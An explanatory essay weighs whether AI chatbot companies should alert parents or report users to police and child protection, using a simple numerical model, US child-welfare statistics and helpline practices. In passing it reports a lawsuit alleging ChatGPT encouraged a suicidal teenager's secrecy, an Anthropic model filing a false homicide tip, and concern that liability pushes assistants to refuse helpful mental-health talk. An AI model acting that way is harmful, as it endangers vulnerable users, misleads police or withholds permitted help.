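Many parents already know about their child's sexuality and accept it. Fisher, Fried and colleagues (2018) surveyed 198 boys aged 14 to 17 who had had sex with other boys or men for *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents*. Two-thirds said their main guardian definitely knew their sexual orientation, and 54 percent said the guardian both knew and was at least somewhat accepting. Far fewer said their guardian knew they were sexually active. Some worried that taking a daily pill to prevent HIV,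 or going to a clinic for it, would make their parents suspicious. Seeing that their son had asked ChatGPT about the pill would give parents the same reason for suspicion.

Pregnancy and contraception raise the same problem, as in the case of Jane, the English 15-year-old whose mother refused consent. OpenAI lists neither subject as a trigger, so an alert would expose a pregnancy only indirectly, for example if it led a worried father to search his daughter's phone. Meta said it would show parents a list of topics, which could reveal more even without an emergency, depending on how detailed it is.

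### When professionals can keep a parent out

US health privacy law usually favors telling parents. Under the privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a parent is normally the child's "personal representative" and can see the child's medical records. The US health department's *Where the HIPAA Privacy Rule applies* answers "In most cases, yes" to the question of whether a provider may tell parents about a troubled teenager.

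But the law lets a doctor refuse to treat a parent who may be dangerous as the child's representative. According to HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Personal Representatives*, the doctor must reasonably believe that the parent has abused or neglected the child or may do so, or that giving the parent that role could endanger the child. The doctor must also judge that it would not be in the child's best interests to give the parent that role. The exception is optional, so a doctor who suspects abuse can still share the records.

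In December 2025 HHS told health providers that it would make parents' access to their children's records an enforcement priority and might fine those who wrongly refused it. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children’s Medical Records* (2025) kept the abuse exception but stressed that a professional must decide patient by patient whether it applies. A clinic therefore can't use the exception to close every teenager's records on the grounds that some parents are violent. The letter did not change the law, according to the UNC School of Government's *Unpacking HHS’s Announcement on Parental Consent, HIPAA, and Access to Medical Records*.

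Some states go further and protect all records on certain subjects. In Minnesota, minors decide who can see their records on pregnancy, sexually transmitted diseases, drug treatment, and physical or sexual abuse. The HIPAA Journal reports that one health provider there excludes those subjects from the records it shows parents of 12- to 17-year-olds. This protects a girl even if she has never told her doctor that her father is violent, whereas the federal exception applies only if the doctor suspects he is.

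Child protection workers follow a similar principle when they report abuse. Under guidance in England, professionals should generally discuss their concerns with the parents before referring a family, unless that would put the child at greater risk. The Ontario clinicians who almost always told parents before reporting were following normal practice, which has an exception for cases like Marcus's. In many American states, an investigator can interview a child at school before the parents know about the report.

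HIPAA covers health plans, most health providers and their contractors. It doesn't generally cover what a teenager types into an ordinary chatbot, so OpenAI would have to adopt such an exception voluntarily. The help page it published in August 2026 describes none. OpenAI's reviewers might hold back an alert in an obvious case, but a teenager can't count on that. Anthropic doesn't need an exception because it sends no parental alerts. Google and Meta tell parents some things about teenagers' use of their assistants, so they face the same problem to varying degrees.

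OpenAI would find the medical exception hard to copy. A doctor can see Marcus alone, look at his back and call his school, while a reviewer can see only what Marcus typed. A teenager who wanted to block an alert could also lie about having a violent father. OpenAI says mental health experts help it assess difficult cases when it considers referring users to the police, so it may have people who could make such judgments.

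A doctor who doesn't involve a parent because of suspected abuse must usually report the suspicion to a child protection agency, so another adult learns that the child is in danger. OpenAI's published policies include no such step. If OpenAI withheld the alert from Marcus's stepfather and did nothing else, perhaps nobody who could reach Marcus would know that he wanted to die.

### The case for telling parents

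Some parents have lost a child after nobody told them about the danger. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their lawsuit, he had told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his suicide attempts, and it thanked him for confiding in it. Jackson reports that Adam's mother, Maria Raine, told NBC News that the chatbot knew he was suicidal and had a plan, yet did nothing. OpenAI launched parental alerts that September.

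Unlike a chatbot or a hotline, a parent at home can sit with a teenager overnight, lock away medicines and guns, or drive to a hospital. A teenager can ignore a hotline number, and Adam Raine's account suggests that some will tell a machine what they have told nobody else. The Vancouver counselor also thought the school's alerts helped, saying of suicidal students, "A lot of times, families don't know." But the counselor said students find a way around the software once they realize it is flagging them.

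The 2021 survey supports alerts for most families. About 76 percent of the students who had seriously considered suicide did not report physical abuse. Some of their parents may be cruel in other ways, but many would want to know and would try to help. If a company never alerted any parents because some are violent, it would leave all of these families uninformed, as the Raines were.

Staying silent can also be fatal for an abused teenager. More than a quarter of the physically abused students in that survey had attempted suicide within a year. Some parents who hit their children would still take them to hospital if they thought the child might die. If Marcus has taken an overdose and his stepfather is the only adult in the house, an alert may be better than nothing, though an ambulance would be better. If he is thinking about suicide but is in no immediate danger, there is time to find someone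 safer to alert.

An alert is hardest to defend when the teenager has already told the assistant that the linked parent beats him. OpenAI then has a specific reason to doubt that the parent will help. A doctor who believed the same account could lawfully refuse to share the boy's records with that parent.

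## When do the gains from reporting outweigh the disclosures lost?

Reporting does more good than secrecy only if enough families in serious danger keep talking and the reports help them. In a simple model with invented values, a company that reports severe cases can lose about a quarter of the families who would have confided in its assistant and still do more good than if it reported nothing. A few false alarms remove much of that margin, and investigators in the United States do not confirm most of the reports they look into.

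### A model with 1,000 families

Imagine 1,000 families with trouble at home who might confide in an AI assistant. Fifty are in severe danger, meaning someone is badly hurting a child or soon will. The other 950 have ordinary problems, such as exhaustion or a teenager who refuses to go to school. All the values in the model illustrate how the parts of the problem fit together and are not estimates.

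If the company never reports anyone, 40 percent of each group confides, which makes 20 severe families and 380 ordinary ones. Let the assistant's help be worth 1 to an ordinary family and 3 to a severe one. The total benefit of secrecy is

20 × 3 + 380 × 1 = 440

Now suppose the company reports every severe case it hears about, and that a report makes help worth 10 to a severe family because somebody can go to the house. Some families may stop confiding. If a share x of each group still does, the total is

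50x × 10 + 950x × 1 = 1,450x

The gains from reporting outweigh the losses if 1,450x is more than 440, so x, the share of families who confide, has to stay above about 30 percent. Without reporting, that share was 40 percent, so the company can lose roughly one in four of the families who would have confided.

In the Ford trial, 72 percent of students would return to a doctor who promised full secrecy and 62 percent to one who stated exceptions, which gives a rough idea of how many might leave. If x fell by the same proportion, it would go from 40 percent to about 34 percent, and the total would be about 499. Suppose the company also wrongly reports 2 percent of the ordinary families who confide, and each of those six or seven families loses 5 through fear and intrusion. The total is then about 467, only 6 percent better than secrecy.

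The table treats that last result as the base case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Total with reporting | Difference from secrecy (440) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops confiding and there are no false alarms | 580 | +140 |
| 34% confide and there are no false alarms | 499 | +59 |
| Base case: 34% confide and the company wrongly reports 2% of ordinary families | 467 | +27 |
| Base case, but only 10 of the 50 severe families confide | 395 | −45 |
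| Base case, but the company wrongly reports 5% of ordinary families | 418 | −22 |
| Base case, but a report makes help worth only 7 | 415 | −25 |
| Base case, but the company misses a quarter of the severe cases | 437 | −3 |

None of these changes is extreme. For example, it would not be surprising if an assistant missed a quarter of severe cases. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that ChatGPT failed to offer more than a quarter of the crisis referrals called for in mental-health tests. Spotting abuse is a different task, but probably a harder one, since children tend to mention abuse indirectly.

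The model treats a family as a single unit, although a report that rescues Marcus could be a disaster for his stepfather. It also sorts families into ordinary and severe ones, but Dana's doesn't clearly belong to either group, because it is ordinary if the fear passes and severe if she shakes the baby.

### If the families in most danger stop talking

The families with the most to hide are likely to be the first to stop confiding in an AI assistant that might report them. At the Maryland clinic, men who had abused children stopped admitting it altogether once psychiatrists had to report them.

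Suppose all 380 ordinary families ignore the policy and still confide, and the company reports none of them. Under secrecy, the 20 severe families received help worth 60 in total. A report is worth 10, so at least six of those 20 families must keep confiding for reporting to match that.

Giving severe cases more weight because a child's life matters more than parenting advice doesn't change how many severe families must keep talking for the gains from reporting to outweigh the losses. If the values for these families were 300 and 1,000 instead of 3 and 10, six of the 20 would still have to keep talking, because the families who stop also have children who might die. The number falls only if the assistant's help does little for a severe family without a report. If that help were worth 1 instead of 3, two families out of 20 would be enough.

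Some children may confide more because they want an adult to step in, as several did on the crisis text line. If 25 of the 50 severe families confided instead of 20, the total would be about 545, even with the base case's false alarms and loss of ordinary families. Reporting could therefore lead abused children to confide more while leading abusive parents to confide less, and an average across all users would not show either effect.

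The result also depends on the share of families in severe danger, which is 5 percent in the model. In the base case, reporting does more harm than good if the share is below about 4 percent, because there are too few rescues to make up for the ordinary families who leave. American agencies confirmed abuse or neglect of 7.2 children per 1,000 in 2024, according to the Child Welfare League of America. The share must be higher among families who tell an assistant about trouble at home, but nobody has published an estimate.

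### What happens to real reports

American child protection agencies received about 4.4 million referrals, or allegations of abuse or neglect, in the 2024 fiscal year. They accepted 47.1 percent of the referrals for a response. Investigators confirmed abuse or neglect for 15.8 percent of the children who received a response and did not confirm it for 56.2 percent. Most of the others were in families that received an assessment with no finding either way, or were not alleged victims. These figures come from the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* series. Child Welfare Monitor, a blog that opposes recent efforts to scale back child protection, analyzes them in *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026).

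So for every child whose abuse investigators confirm, there are three to four for whom they don't confirm abuse. If an AI company's reports turned out the same way, it would wrongly report about 61 families, rather than the base case's six or seven, along with the 17 severe ones. The total would fall from 467 to about 193, far below the total under secrecy.

That is too harsh, because an unconfirmed report is not necessarily a false alarm. Child Welfare Monitor points out that adults and children don't always tell investigators the truth and that the youngest children can't describe what happened. It also cites research in which a report predicted later reports and a child's development almost as well as a confirmed report did. The confirmed rate was 1.2 children per 1,000 in New Jersey and 15.4 in Maine, and it is hard to believe abuse is 13 times as common in Maine. Many unconfirmed investigations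 probably also harm a family by less than 5. If the figure were 1 for each, the total would be about 438, almost the same as for secrecy.

Agencies turn away more than half of referrals, which spares many families a visit but also makes a report less likely to help. One reason is that a referral contains too little information to act on, and an AI company may have only an email address and whatever the user typed. By contrast, professionals made over 70 percent of the referrals that agencies accepted in 2023, according to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*. Many of these came from police officers and school staff, who have often met the child.

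Even a confirmed report may not bring help. Among children whom agencies confirmed as abused or neglected in 2024, 296,738, or about 56 percent, received services afterwards. Suppose a report in a severe case is worth 10 when services follow and 3 when they don't, because the family is then left with the assistant's help. The average value of a report is then 6.9, and the base case falls to about 413.

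This calculation may undervalue reports, since an arrest or a move to a grandparent's house can protect a child even if the agency provides no services. Agencies also provided services to 583,698 children for whom they had not confirmed abuse. Some of those families presumably welcomed the help, while others may have accepted it because they were afraid to refuse.

### How often do AI companies get it wrong?

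Nobody outside the companies knows when the gains outweigh the losses. OpenAI's planned safety report may not help, because the company has not said which figures it will include, according to Rijo. Because OpenAI sets a high threshold for going to the police, its reports are probably false alarms less often than teachers' reports are, but it probably also misses more children who need help.

Two publicized referrals show how much the outcome of a report depends on evidence from outside the chat. In one, OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida who had described to ChatGPT plans to rape and kill an ex-girlfriend. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting, says the police visited the woman and learned she had saved screenshots of his harassing messages. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges in August 2026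 and received eight years of probation.

In the other case, Anthropic reported the San Francisco user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive. He told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police neither charged nor detained him, according to *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post. He may have been telling the truth, or he may have said it out of fear. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in the article that current models cannot reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. According to a related Al Jazeera headline from that month, an Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

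A child protection worker would often have less evidence than the Florida police did. If Dana writes that she is afraid of shaking her son and hasn't done it, there are no bruises to photograph and no messages to anyone else, so an investigator would have to judge what she might do.

### One policy for a billion users

The Youth AI Safety Institute found that 40 percent of Americans aged 9 to 17 mentioned ChatGPT when asked about chatbots. With so many users, a small error rate would still affect many people, and most reports could be wrong even if reviewers were careful.

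Suppose software and reviewers together catch 90 percent of severe cases and wrongly flag 2 percent of ordinary ones. If 5,000 of every 100,000 conversations about family trouble are severe, as in the model, the company makes 4,500 correct reports and 1,900 false ones. If only 100 are severe, it makes 90 correct reports and almost 2,000 false ones. About 96 percent of the families reported in the second case are in no serious danger, even though the reviewers are just as skilled. A school nurse partly avoids this problem because she usually has a reason to look closely at a particular child, whereas a company scans everyone.

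Investigators would also have to spend time on these reports that they could have spent on other children. If one ChatGPT user in 100,000 prompted a report each week, there would be 10,000 reports a week worldwide. American child protection agencies received about 84,000 referrals a week in 2024 from all sources. The model doesn't include the time taken from other children, which could be large in places that already have too few investigators.

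News of one mishandled report could silence users of every company's assistant on the same day. In the base case, once false alarms are included, the gains from reporting outweigh the losses only if at least 32.5 percent of families confide, and 34.4 percent do. If a news story silenced one in 17 of those families, the losses would outweigh the gains.

Coverage of the Florida man's case has already raised this possibility. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026; roughly, "The first person locked up after an AI called the police") warns that users who fear monitoring will censor themselves, so that people who need help stay hidden. OpenAI seems to have been right to act in this case, but the coverage could still frighten someone like Dana, who may remember only that ChatGPT told the police.

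A single policy is easier to correct, however. A company that found it was reporting too many harmless families could change its rule for everyone within days, while a legislature might need years to change the habits of thousands of schools and clinics. But the company would need to learn how its reports turned out, and police and child protection agencies may be unable or unwilling to tell it. Families reported under the same rule in Brazil and Florida would also enter very different systems, and a false alarm may do far more harm in one place than in the other.

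### Where do the people who leave go?

In the base case, about 56 families stop confiding, including three severe cases, and the model assumes they get no help. That could be too pessimistic, because some may find help elsewhere. If half of them found equally good help, the total with reporting would rise from 467 to about 497, and if all of them did, it would rise to about 528.

It could also be too optimistic. If the families who left went to, say, a hostile forum that harmed them as much as the assistant helps an ordinary family, the total would fall to about 411.

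An open-weight model, whose developer has released the files needed to run it, is one of the easier alternatives to an assistant that reports users. Anyone with a good enough computer can download one and talk to it without any company seeing the conversation. Dana might get sensible advice from it about putting the baby down and leaving the room. But a father planning to hurt his son could use the same model, and nobody would be able to report him. If the people with the most to hide are also the most willing to switch, a company that reports users could end up monitoring mainly the families who least need it.

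Companies also cut some users off. ChatGPT will be able to end chats with users who seem fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause their accounts after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Some of these users may calm down or call a friend, while others may open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbot users do either.

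A law that applied to every company would stop users from escaping a reporting rule by switching to a competitor. It would not cover models that people run on their own computers, and it would eliminate services that monitor conversations without reporting them, which some frightened parents might otherwise have used.

### Proposals for a duty to report

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, law professor Anat Lior (2026) argues for giving AI companies a narrow version of the therapist's duty to warn. By Lior's count, 29 US states require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 allow them to, and four have no rule. In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior proposes that the companies' duty apply only after their system has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case.

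Courts might impose a similar duty without legislation. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh calls the argument for imposing one on AI therapy apps legally plausible, because judges created the original duty.

Lior names three difficulties: even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, a company has far more users than a therapist has patients, and many violent messages name no victim. A broad duty might also encourage companies to stop monitoring so that they could claim they never saw the messages, although Lior expects courts to reject that excuse.

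A narrow duty would keep false alarms low, but it would also help few families. Suppose it led to a report for one in ten of the severe families who confide. Even with no false alarms, reporting would beat secrecy only if the share of families who confide stayed above about 39 percent, compared with 40 percent under secrecy. If the reports were worth 100 each because they prevented killings, that threshold would drop to 28 percent. The case for a narrow duty therefore depends on identifying the few conversations where a life is at stake, and on other users understanding how few those are.

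I doubt that many would. 

The women who avoided asking chatbots about abortion were afraid even though they knew of no case in which such a question had led to a prosecution. Lior argues that a duty to warn suits AI companies better than therapists because the companies owe their users less confidentiality. But people confide in chatbots as if they were private, so a weak legal right to secrecy doesn't mean there is little trust to lose. Edwards's estimate that mandatory duties to warn for therapists raised homicides is shaky, but it is a reason not to assume such duties are harmless.

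Lior's proposal would also do nothing for Marcus, who is the victim and threatens nobody.

In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a post for a University of Minnesota law journal, Heather Van Dort instead proposes requiring companies to send serious threats flagged by their software to a tipline, with a panel of experts deciding whether to involve the police. She bases this on the American system for reporting child sexual abuse imagery, which fines the largest companies up to $850,000 for failing to report.

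Expert screening could prevent many needless police visits, which Van Dort accepts can startle people and end in serious harm. If screening cut false alarms in the base case from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the total would rise from 467 to about 491. But users might fear a tipline as much as they fear the police, and the gain would disappear if the share who confide fell from 34 percent to below 33 percent.

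Conversations are also harder to judge than imagery, which weakens the comparison between them. A reviewer can usually recognize an abusive image from the image alone, but a sentence about hurting a child may be a plan, a fear or a line from a novel. Facing a large fine for failing to report and no penalty for reporting too much, companies would probably report all three. OpenAI alone files almost 5,000 imagery reports a week, and a similar number of ambiguous conversations would take a great many experts to review.

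In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, the technology policy think tank ITIF makes the proposal that comes closest to covering Marcus. It wants Congress to give AI companions that act like teachers, therapists or nurses duties to report abuse similar to those of their human counterparts. It warns that a loose definition would cover too many products.

If "similar duties" means reporting on reasonable suspicion, the American figures on unconfirmed reports are the best available guide. Using them gives a total between 193 and 438, depending on how much an unconfirmed report harms a family. ITIF also argues that broad legal duties may lead companies afraid of lawsuits to block helpful conversations about mental health, and this applies to its own proposal. If such caution reduced the value of the assistant's help to an ordinary family from 1 to 0.9,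 the base case would drop to about 434, just below the total under secrecy.

Canadian politicians have pushed for broader accountability since the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). British Columbia's attorney general has also asked for changes to the Criminal Code (iNFOnews.ca, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

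### Objections from privacy and family-rights critics

Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far", though she found it hard to dismiss the danger of AI helping someone commit a mass killing. Her objection applies even if no family is ever wrongly reported, because people lose something when a company has to read their private conversations. If that loss were 0.1 for each family that confides, the base case would fall to about 432. OpenAI already scans chats, so a duty to report would add less surveillance there than at a company that doesn't.

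Family-rights critics object to what happens after the report. Child Welfare Monitor, which disagrees with them, says they believe that agencies police families in a racist way, mistake poverty for neglect and do children more harm than good. In the model's terms, they think the benefit of a report is much less than 10 and the harm of a false alarm is more than 5. If a report left a family in a severe case worse off than the assistant's help alone, reporting would be worse than not reporting even if nobody stopped confiding.

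The evidence doesn't support going that far for every family. Some parents in Fong and McCarthy's interviews got beds, food or housing help through an agency, and a child whose father is breaking their bones needs more than advice. The critics have a stronger case on neglect, which is easier to confuse with poverty than physical abuse is, so a company could accept their argument when a child describes an empty fridge and still report a broken arm.

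### What child protection agencies want

Many American agencies are trying to receive fewer reports. Child Welfare Monitor describes states that have rewritten their training to discourage reports about poverty, or set up "warmlines" that families can call for help without starting an investigation. Agencies accepted 57.6 percent of referrals in 2017 but only 47.1 percent in 2024. Child Trends suggests that professionals may need more training in when to offer a family support instead of reporting it. Agencies asking teachers to be more selective would probably not welcome thousands of extra reports from AI assistants.

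Child Welfare Monitor argues that these reforms have gone too far. It cites research suggesting that anonymous reports save children's lives, and notes that referrals in Texas fell from 249,283 to 233,112 in the year after the state banned anonymous reports. Confirmed cases rose in Western Australia after it introduced a reporting duty, which also suggests that more reporting can uncover more abuse. But the teachers and nurses there could see the children, while an AI company would depend on families to keep describing what happens at home.

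## Can an assistant protect children and still be confided in?

An assistant can probably do both for many families if it explains early what it may pass on, reports only danger to life, and helps people tell someone themselves. Helplines and clinics have used these methods for years, and some have published how often they break a confidence. Nobody has tested whether the methods would keep people talking to an AI. Each method also leaves some children in danger whom a stricter reporting rule might have helped.

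### Stating the limits before a disclosure

Healthy Families America sends visitors to the homes of pregnant women and new parents in difficulty. Its visitors are mandated reporters and must say so when a family enrolls. One visitor said the disclosure "sort of sticks out of everything we've said". Most clients did not like answering questions about drugs.

*Development of an Electronic Screening and Brief Intervention* (Dauber, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes a program designed to get around this. The mother answers questions about drinking and drug use on a tablet or her own phone, in two 20-minute sessions narrated by a cartoon character. The home visitor never sees her answers. One part acknowledges that many mothers fear the child protection agency and explains when visitors have to report drug use and when they don't. It also suggests ways to raise a worry with the visitor without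 admitting to using drugs. The program asks about drug use in the three months before pregnancy because women answer that question more accurately than one about current use.

Dauber and colleagues developed the program through interviews with 17 home visitors and seven clients in New Jersey, but nobody had tested its effect when they described it. In two randomized trials, an earlier version for women who had just given birth reduced drug use at three months, but the effect was no longer statistically significant at six months. A trial of a different set of computer sessions, also delivered through home visits, found no effect on drug use. A private conversation with a computer may help some mothers, but it isn't known whether explaining the reporting rule makes them more open.

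Other evidence suggests that a warning alone discourages people from confiding. Most of the domestic violence survivors who received one changed what they said, and the students in Ford's trial were less willing to return to a doctor who listed exceptions to confidentiality. But those warnings left people to guess whether what they said would be reported. The New Jersey program tells a mother what would be reported and gives her a safe way to ask about it. An AI assistant could do this well. Dana could ask what usually happens when a mother tells a nurse she is afraid of losing her temper, and get a detailed answer without saying anything about herself.

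The drawback is that a question about "a mother" can hide an emergency. Some of the home visitors worried that a client would type something that should prompt a call to the agency, and that the visitors would never know.

### Helplines that rarely break a confidence

Childline is a free British helpline for people under 19, run by a charity, the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC). Children can call, email or chat online. According to Childline's *Our confidentiality promise*, counselors may tell someone else only if

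- the child asks them to
- they believe somebody's life is in danger
- the person hurting the child is in a position of trust and could hurt other children, such as a teacher or a police officer
- the child is seriously hurting another person
- another child is being hurt who can't tell anyone or doesn't understand what is happening
- the law requires it, for example in a court case.

The list doesn't include a parent hitting a teenager. If Marcus lived in Britain and told Childline about the belt, the counselor would probably keep it secret unless he wanted help or his life seemed to be in danger. If he added that his stepfather had thrown his three-year-old sister across a room, the counselor might have to tell someone, because she is too young to speak for herself. The counselor might not keep the secret for a much younger boy either, since NSPCC's *Childline*, a page for professionals,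 describes an exception for children who are too young to make such a decision.

The list is long, but children can easily tell whether it applies to them, and a child who is still unsure can ask whether something would stay confidential before saying it. Childline also says that it can see a caller's phone number or an online user's IP address, but passes these on only with permission or when one of the exceptions applies.

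The Childline annual review for 2017/18, NSPCC's *The courage to talk*, shows how often counselors contacted an outside agency.

| Main concern | Counseling sessions | Sessions that led to a referral | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or feelings | 24,549 | 2,735 | 11% |
| Physical abuse | 6,901 | 368 | 5% |
| Sexual abuse | 10,878 | 178 | 2% |
| Self-harm | 13,266 | 127 | 1% |
| All sessions | 278,440 | 4,278 | 1.5% |

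About two-thirds of the referrals went to the police and 9 percent to children's services. Based on the totals in CYP Now's *NSPCC reports rise in children seeking mental health support*, the overall referral rate rose to 2.3 percent the following year. These figures include referrals that the child wanted, so the share made against a child's wishes must be lower.

The same charity, the NSPCC, runs a separate helpline for adults worried about a child, and it reports that 3 in 10 contacts there led to a referral in 2023/24. The two services have different rules because a child who reports a beating has to go on living in the house, while a neighbor who reports one has little to lose if the charity acts.

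In 32,006 of the 2017/18 sessions, the child said that Childline, which keeps most of what children say confidential, was the first place they had talked about the problem. This doesn't prove that confidentiality drew them in, since the service is also free and open all night.

The drawback of this secrecy is that about 95 percent of the sessions about physical abuse ended without a referral. Some of those children had called several times, and others may have gone on to tell a relative or a teacher. But counselors must have heard about many ongoing beatings without telling anyone.

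A high threshold also makes each decision harder, and counselors sometimes get it wrong. In June 2026 the NSPCC admitted that it had not passed on 37 high-risk contacts quickly enough, as Civil Society's *Regulator in contact with NSPCC over Childline referrals error* (2026) reports. All 37 came from a six-month period (Eichler, *NSPCC admits failing to report high-risk child contacts to councils*, 2026). One young person had disclosed something that Childline should have reported to the police immediately. Routine inspections revealed the failure, so a service that promises confidentiality needs someone to check the cases it did not report.

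### When a crisis line sends the police

American crisis lines can also send help without the person's consent. 988's policy is to use "the least invasive intervention" and to call emergency services only if other attempts fail, according to CBS News. Counselors can't see a caller's exact location, but in rare cases they can ask a 911 dispatcher to find it. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) describes one method, in which the phone company turns on the phone's GPS, wifi and Bluetooth even if the caller had turned them off.

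Trans Lifeline, which runs a hotline for transgender people, has campaigned against this practice. WFYI (2024) reports that nearly 90 percent of participants in the group's study did not want any contact with emergency services, and 80 percent did not want to go to hospital. One of the researchers said that callers may not know that the police could become involved. People who volunteer for such a study may well be more critical than other callers, but their complaint about consent applies to anyone who calls without knowing this.

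Counselors surveyed by CrisisCrowd reported police interventions without consent in under 1 percent of 988 contacts on average, although some thought their own center used them too readily. Yet fewer than a third of severely distressed people who had used 988 said they were likely to use it again, according to a CNN article quoted by Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry. The article gave no reason, and they may simply have found the call unhelpful.

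Childline contacts outside agencies at least as often as 988 sends the police without the caller's consent, so a low rate is not enough to explain why children trust it. What it tells children beforehand may matter more. Childline says it will always try to talk to the child before breaking a confidence, about whom to tell and what might happen. If it can't, it sends the child an explanation afterwards, and it also asks the agency what action the agency took.

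Emergency referrals frighten children. Gill and Thomas (2022), in *Childline referrals*, interviewed young people whom Childline had referred. Many had been scared and shocked, but some had also felt that someone was taking them seriously. Some said they talked more openly with their families afterwards, while others said nothing had changed. An AI company could copy Childline's practice of explaining a referral before and after making it, except where a warning might help someone carry out an attack.

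The threshold for intervening may also drop over time. Kids Helpline, an Australian service, made 5,190 crisis interventions in 2025, 350 percent more than in 2018, according to The Daily Aus' *Kids Helpline contacts authorities 5,190 times in 2025*. The service said that stigma was making young people wait until they were in crisis. Counselors may also have become more cautious, and we can't separate the two explanations using the total alone.

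### Treatment for people who fear they will abuse a child

Maryland's clinic lost its self-referred patients when psychiatrists had to report them. German therapists, by contrast, have no general duty to report past abuse, and can commit a crime by breaking a patient's confidence without good reason. Since 2005, the Dunkelfeld project at the Charité hospital in Berlin has offered free, confidential therapy to people who are sexually attracted to children and want help not to act on it. *Dunkelfeld* ("dark field") is the German term for crimes that never reach the police.

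The project has persuaded men to come forward. In a 2015 article in the *Journal of Sexual Medicine*, Klaus Beier and colleagues reported that 319 men had expressed interest by 2011. They compared 53 treated men with 22 on a waiting list. The treated men became better at controlling their sexual behavior and less inclined to excuse abuse, while those on the waiting list did not change.

It is much less clear that the therapy prevented abuse. About a fifth of the treated men who had previously abused a child said they did so again during treatment, and about nine in ten of those who had used abuse images kept using them. The researchers had not assigned men to the two groups at random. In 2019 Andreas Mokros and Rainer Banse reanalyzed the published results and found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so the therapy may have had no effect. But both groups were small,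 and a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

Critics also object to the secrecy, because a therapist may learn that a patient is still abusing a child and have no duty to tell the authorities. The therapist can try to persuade him to move out or tell his partner, but the child's safety depends on his agreeing. Supporters answer that under a reporting law the same man would not have come for treatment, and the Maryland figures suggest that they are often right. But the argument for secrecy also depends on the treatment working.

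Stop It Now, a helpline in the United Kingdom, lets callers stay anonymous but doesn't keep everything they say secret. A caller can describe his behavior without giving his name, but if he identifies himself and a child is at risk, staff may pass the information on. The helpline's *Safeguarding and disclosure* tells professionals never to keep concerns about a child to themselves, and that they don't need anyone's consent to share them. In a 2014 evaluation by NatCen, a British research institute, users said the helpline had helped them change, but the study had no comparison group.

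From March 2022, people in the United Kingdom who searched Pornhub for terms linked to child abuse saw a warning and a chatbot that offered to direct them to the Stop It Now helpline. A University of Tasmania evaluation found that the chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times in 18 months and led to 1,656 requests for information, but only about 68 calls or chats with the helpline. Searches for such material fell over the period. The warning may have caused most of that fall, since so few people went on to talk to anyone.

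The best evidence that anonymous online help can change behavior comes from a Swedish trial. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute recruited 160 people on the dark web who used child abuse images and randomly assigned them to eight weeks of online therapy or a placebo program. The therapy group cut their viewing time more than the placebo group, though the difference was small and based on participants' own reports. An AI assistant could refer such users to a service like this without learning who they are, but that would give up the chance to identify some men who are abusing a child.

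### Helping someone make their own report

An assistant can also help a child tell an adult, without sending an alert. Childline's counselors often give this kind of help. NSPCC's *Young people's experiences of suicidal thoughts and feelings* (2025) summarizes the words of a 14-year-old girl who was having suicidal thoughts. Her father was too busy to listen and her stepmother did not believe in mental illness, so she wanted Childline to "go around them and speak straight to my social worker", whom she liked but could not talk to in person. A 15-year-old wanted help planning what to say to her mental health service because she had been hiding from it how bad things were.

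An assistant could do the second of these jobs today. It could help Marcus write down what happened and when, decide whether to tell a teacher or an aunt, and practice his first sentence. A child who prepares this way on Sunday night may be able to tell someone on Monday. The assistant should also tell Marcus that the teacher will have to report it, so that he isn't surprised.

The first job is harder because somebody has to make the call. Childline can do that if the child provides a full name, address, date of birth and school. An AI company could offer a button that lets the child send the conversation to a helpline whose staff can act on it. Marcus could tell his story first and then decide whether to press it, much as children on Crisis Text Line can decide whether to give a name.

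This approach leaves the decision to the people who are most frightened. It does little for a six-year-old, or for a boy whose stepfather has convinced him that the beatings are his fault.

### Choosing who gets the alert

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, introduced in May 2026, lets an adult choose one other adult whom the company may alert. The contact has a week to accept the invitation. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature covers only conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern. If software flags such a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may alert the contact. Human reviewers can read the conversation for this purpose only after that warning. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that leaves out what the user wrote.

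The user therefore knows who might receive an alert, has agreed to it in advance, and is told that one may be sent before a human reviewer reads the conversation. OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT would also suggest ways to start a conversation with the contact, so some users may speak to that person before any alert is sent. The company aims to finish its review within an hour. It does not appear to have published how many people have chosen a contact or what happened after the alerts.

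Dana could name her sister as someone to alert, but OpenAI would not alert her sister about a fear of shaking the baby. Letting users opt in to such alerts might help more than a police referral. Her sister could drive over and hold the baby while Dana sleeps. She could also panic and call the child protection agency, and in the about 17 states where everyone must report suspected child abuse, the law might require her to.

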